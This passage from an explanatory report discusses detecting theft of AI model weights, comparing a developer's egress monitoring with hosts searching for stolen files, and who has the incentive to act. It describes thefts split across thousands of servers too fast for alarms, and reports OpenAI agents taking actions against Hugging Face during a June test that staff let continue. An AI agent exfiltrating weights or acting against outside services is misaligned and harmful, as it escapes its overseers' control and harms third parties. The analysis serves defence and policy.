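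Rinberg and colleagues also describe thefts too fast for any person to stop, such as 10,000 servers each leaking one ten-thousandth of a model at once. A host's alarm would come too late to stop these thefts. A theft that takes years, on the other hand, may yield a model that is no longer worth having. Evidence from the destination can help most against thefts that last days or weeks.

#### Who pays and who can act

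Egress monitoring protects the secrets of the developer that pays for it, but a host that searches for stolen files mostly protects other companies. Hosts are therefore likely to search less than would be worthwhile overall, unless developers help pay for it or the same search also catches abuse that costs the host money.

A developer can monitor its own egress without anyone's permission, but outsiders can't check that monitoring. When OpenAI's staff let the June run continue, no outside company knew about the decision, so none could question it. Destination monitoring can expose a developer's mistake, but a host can't switch off an agent that runs on someone else's hardware. The tests at OpenAI continued for six days after the agents' last recorded action against Hugging Face.
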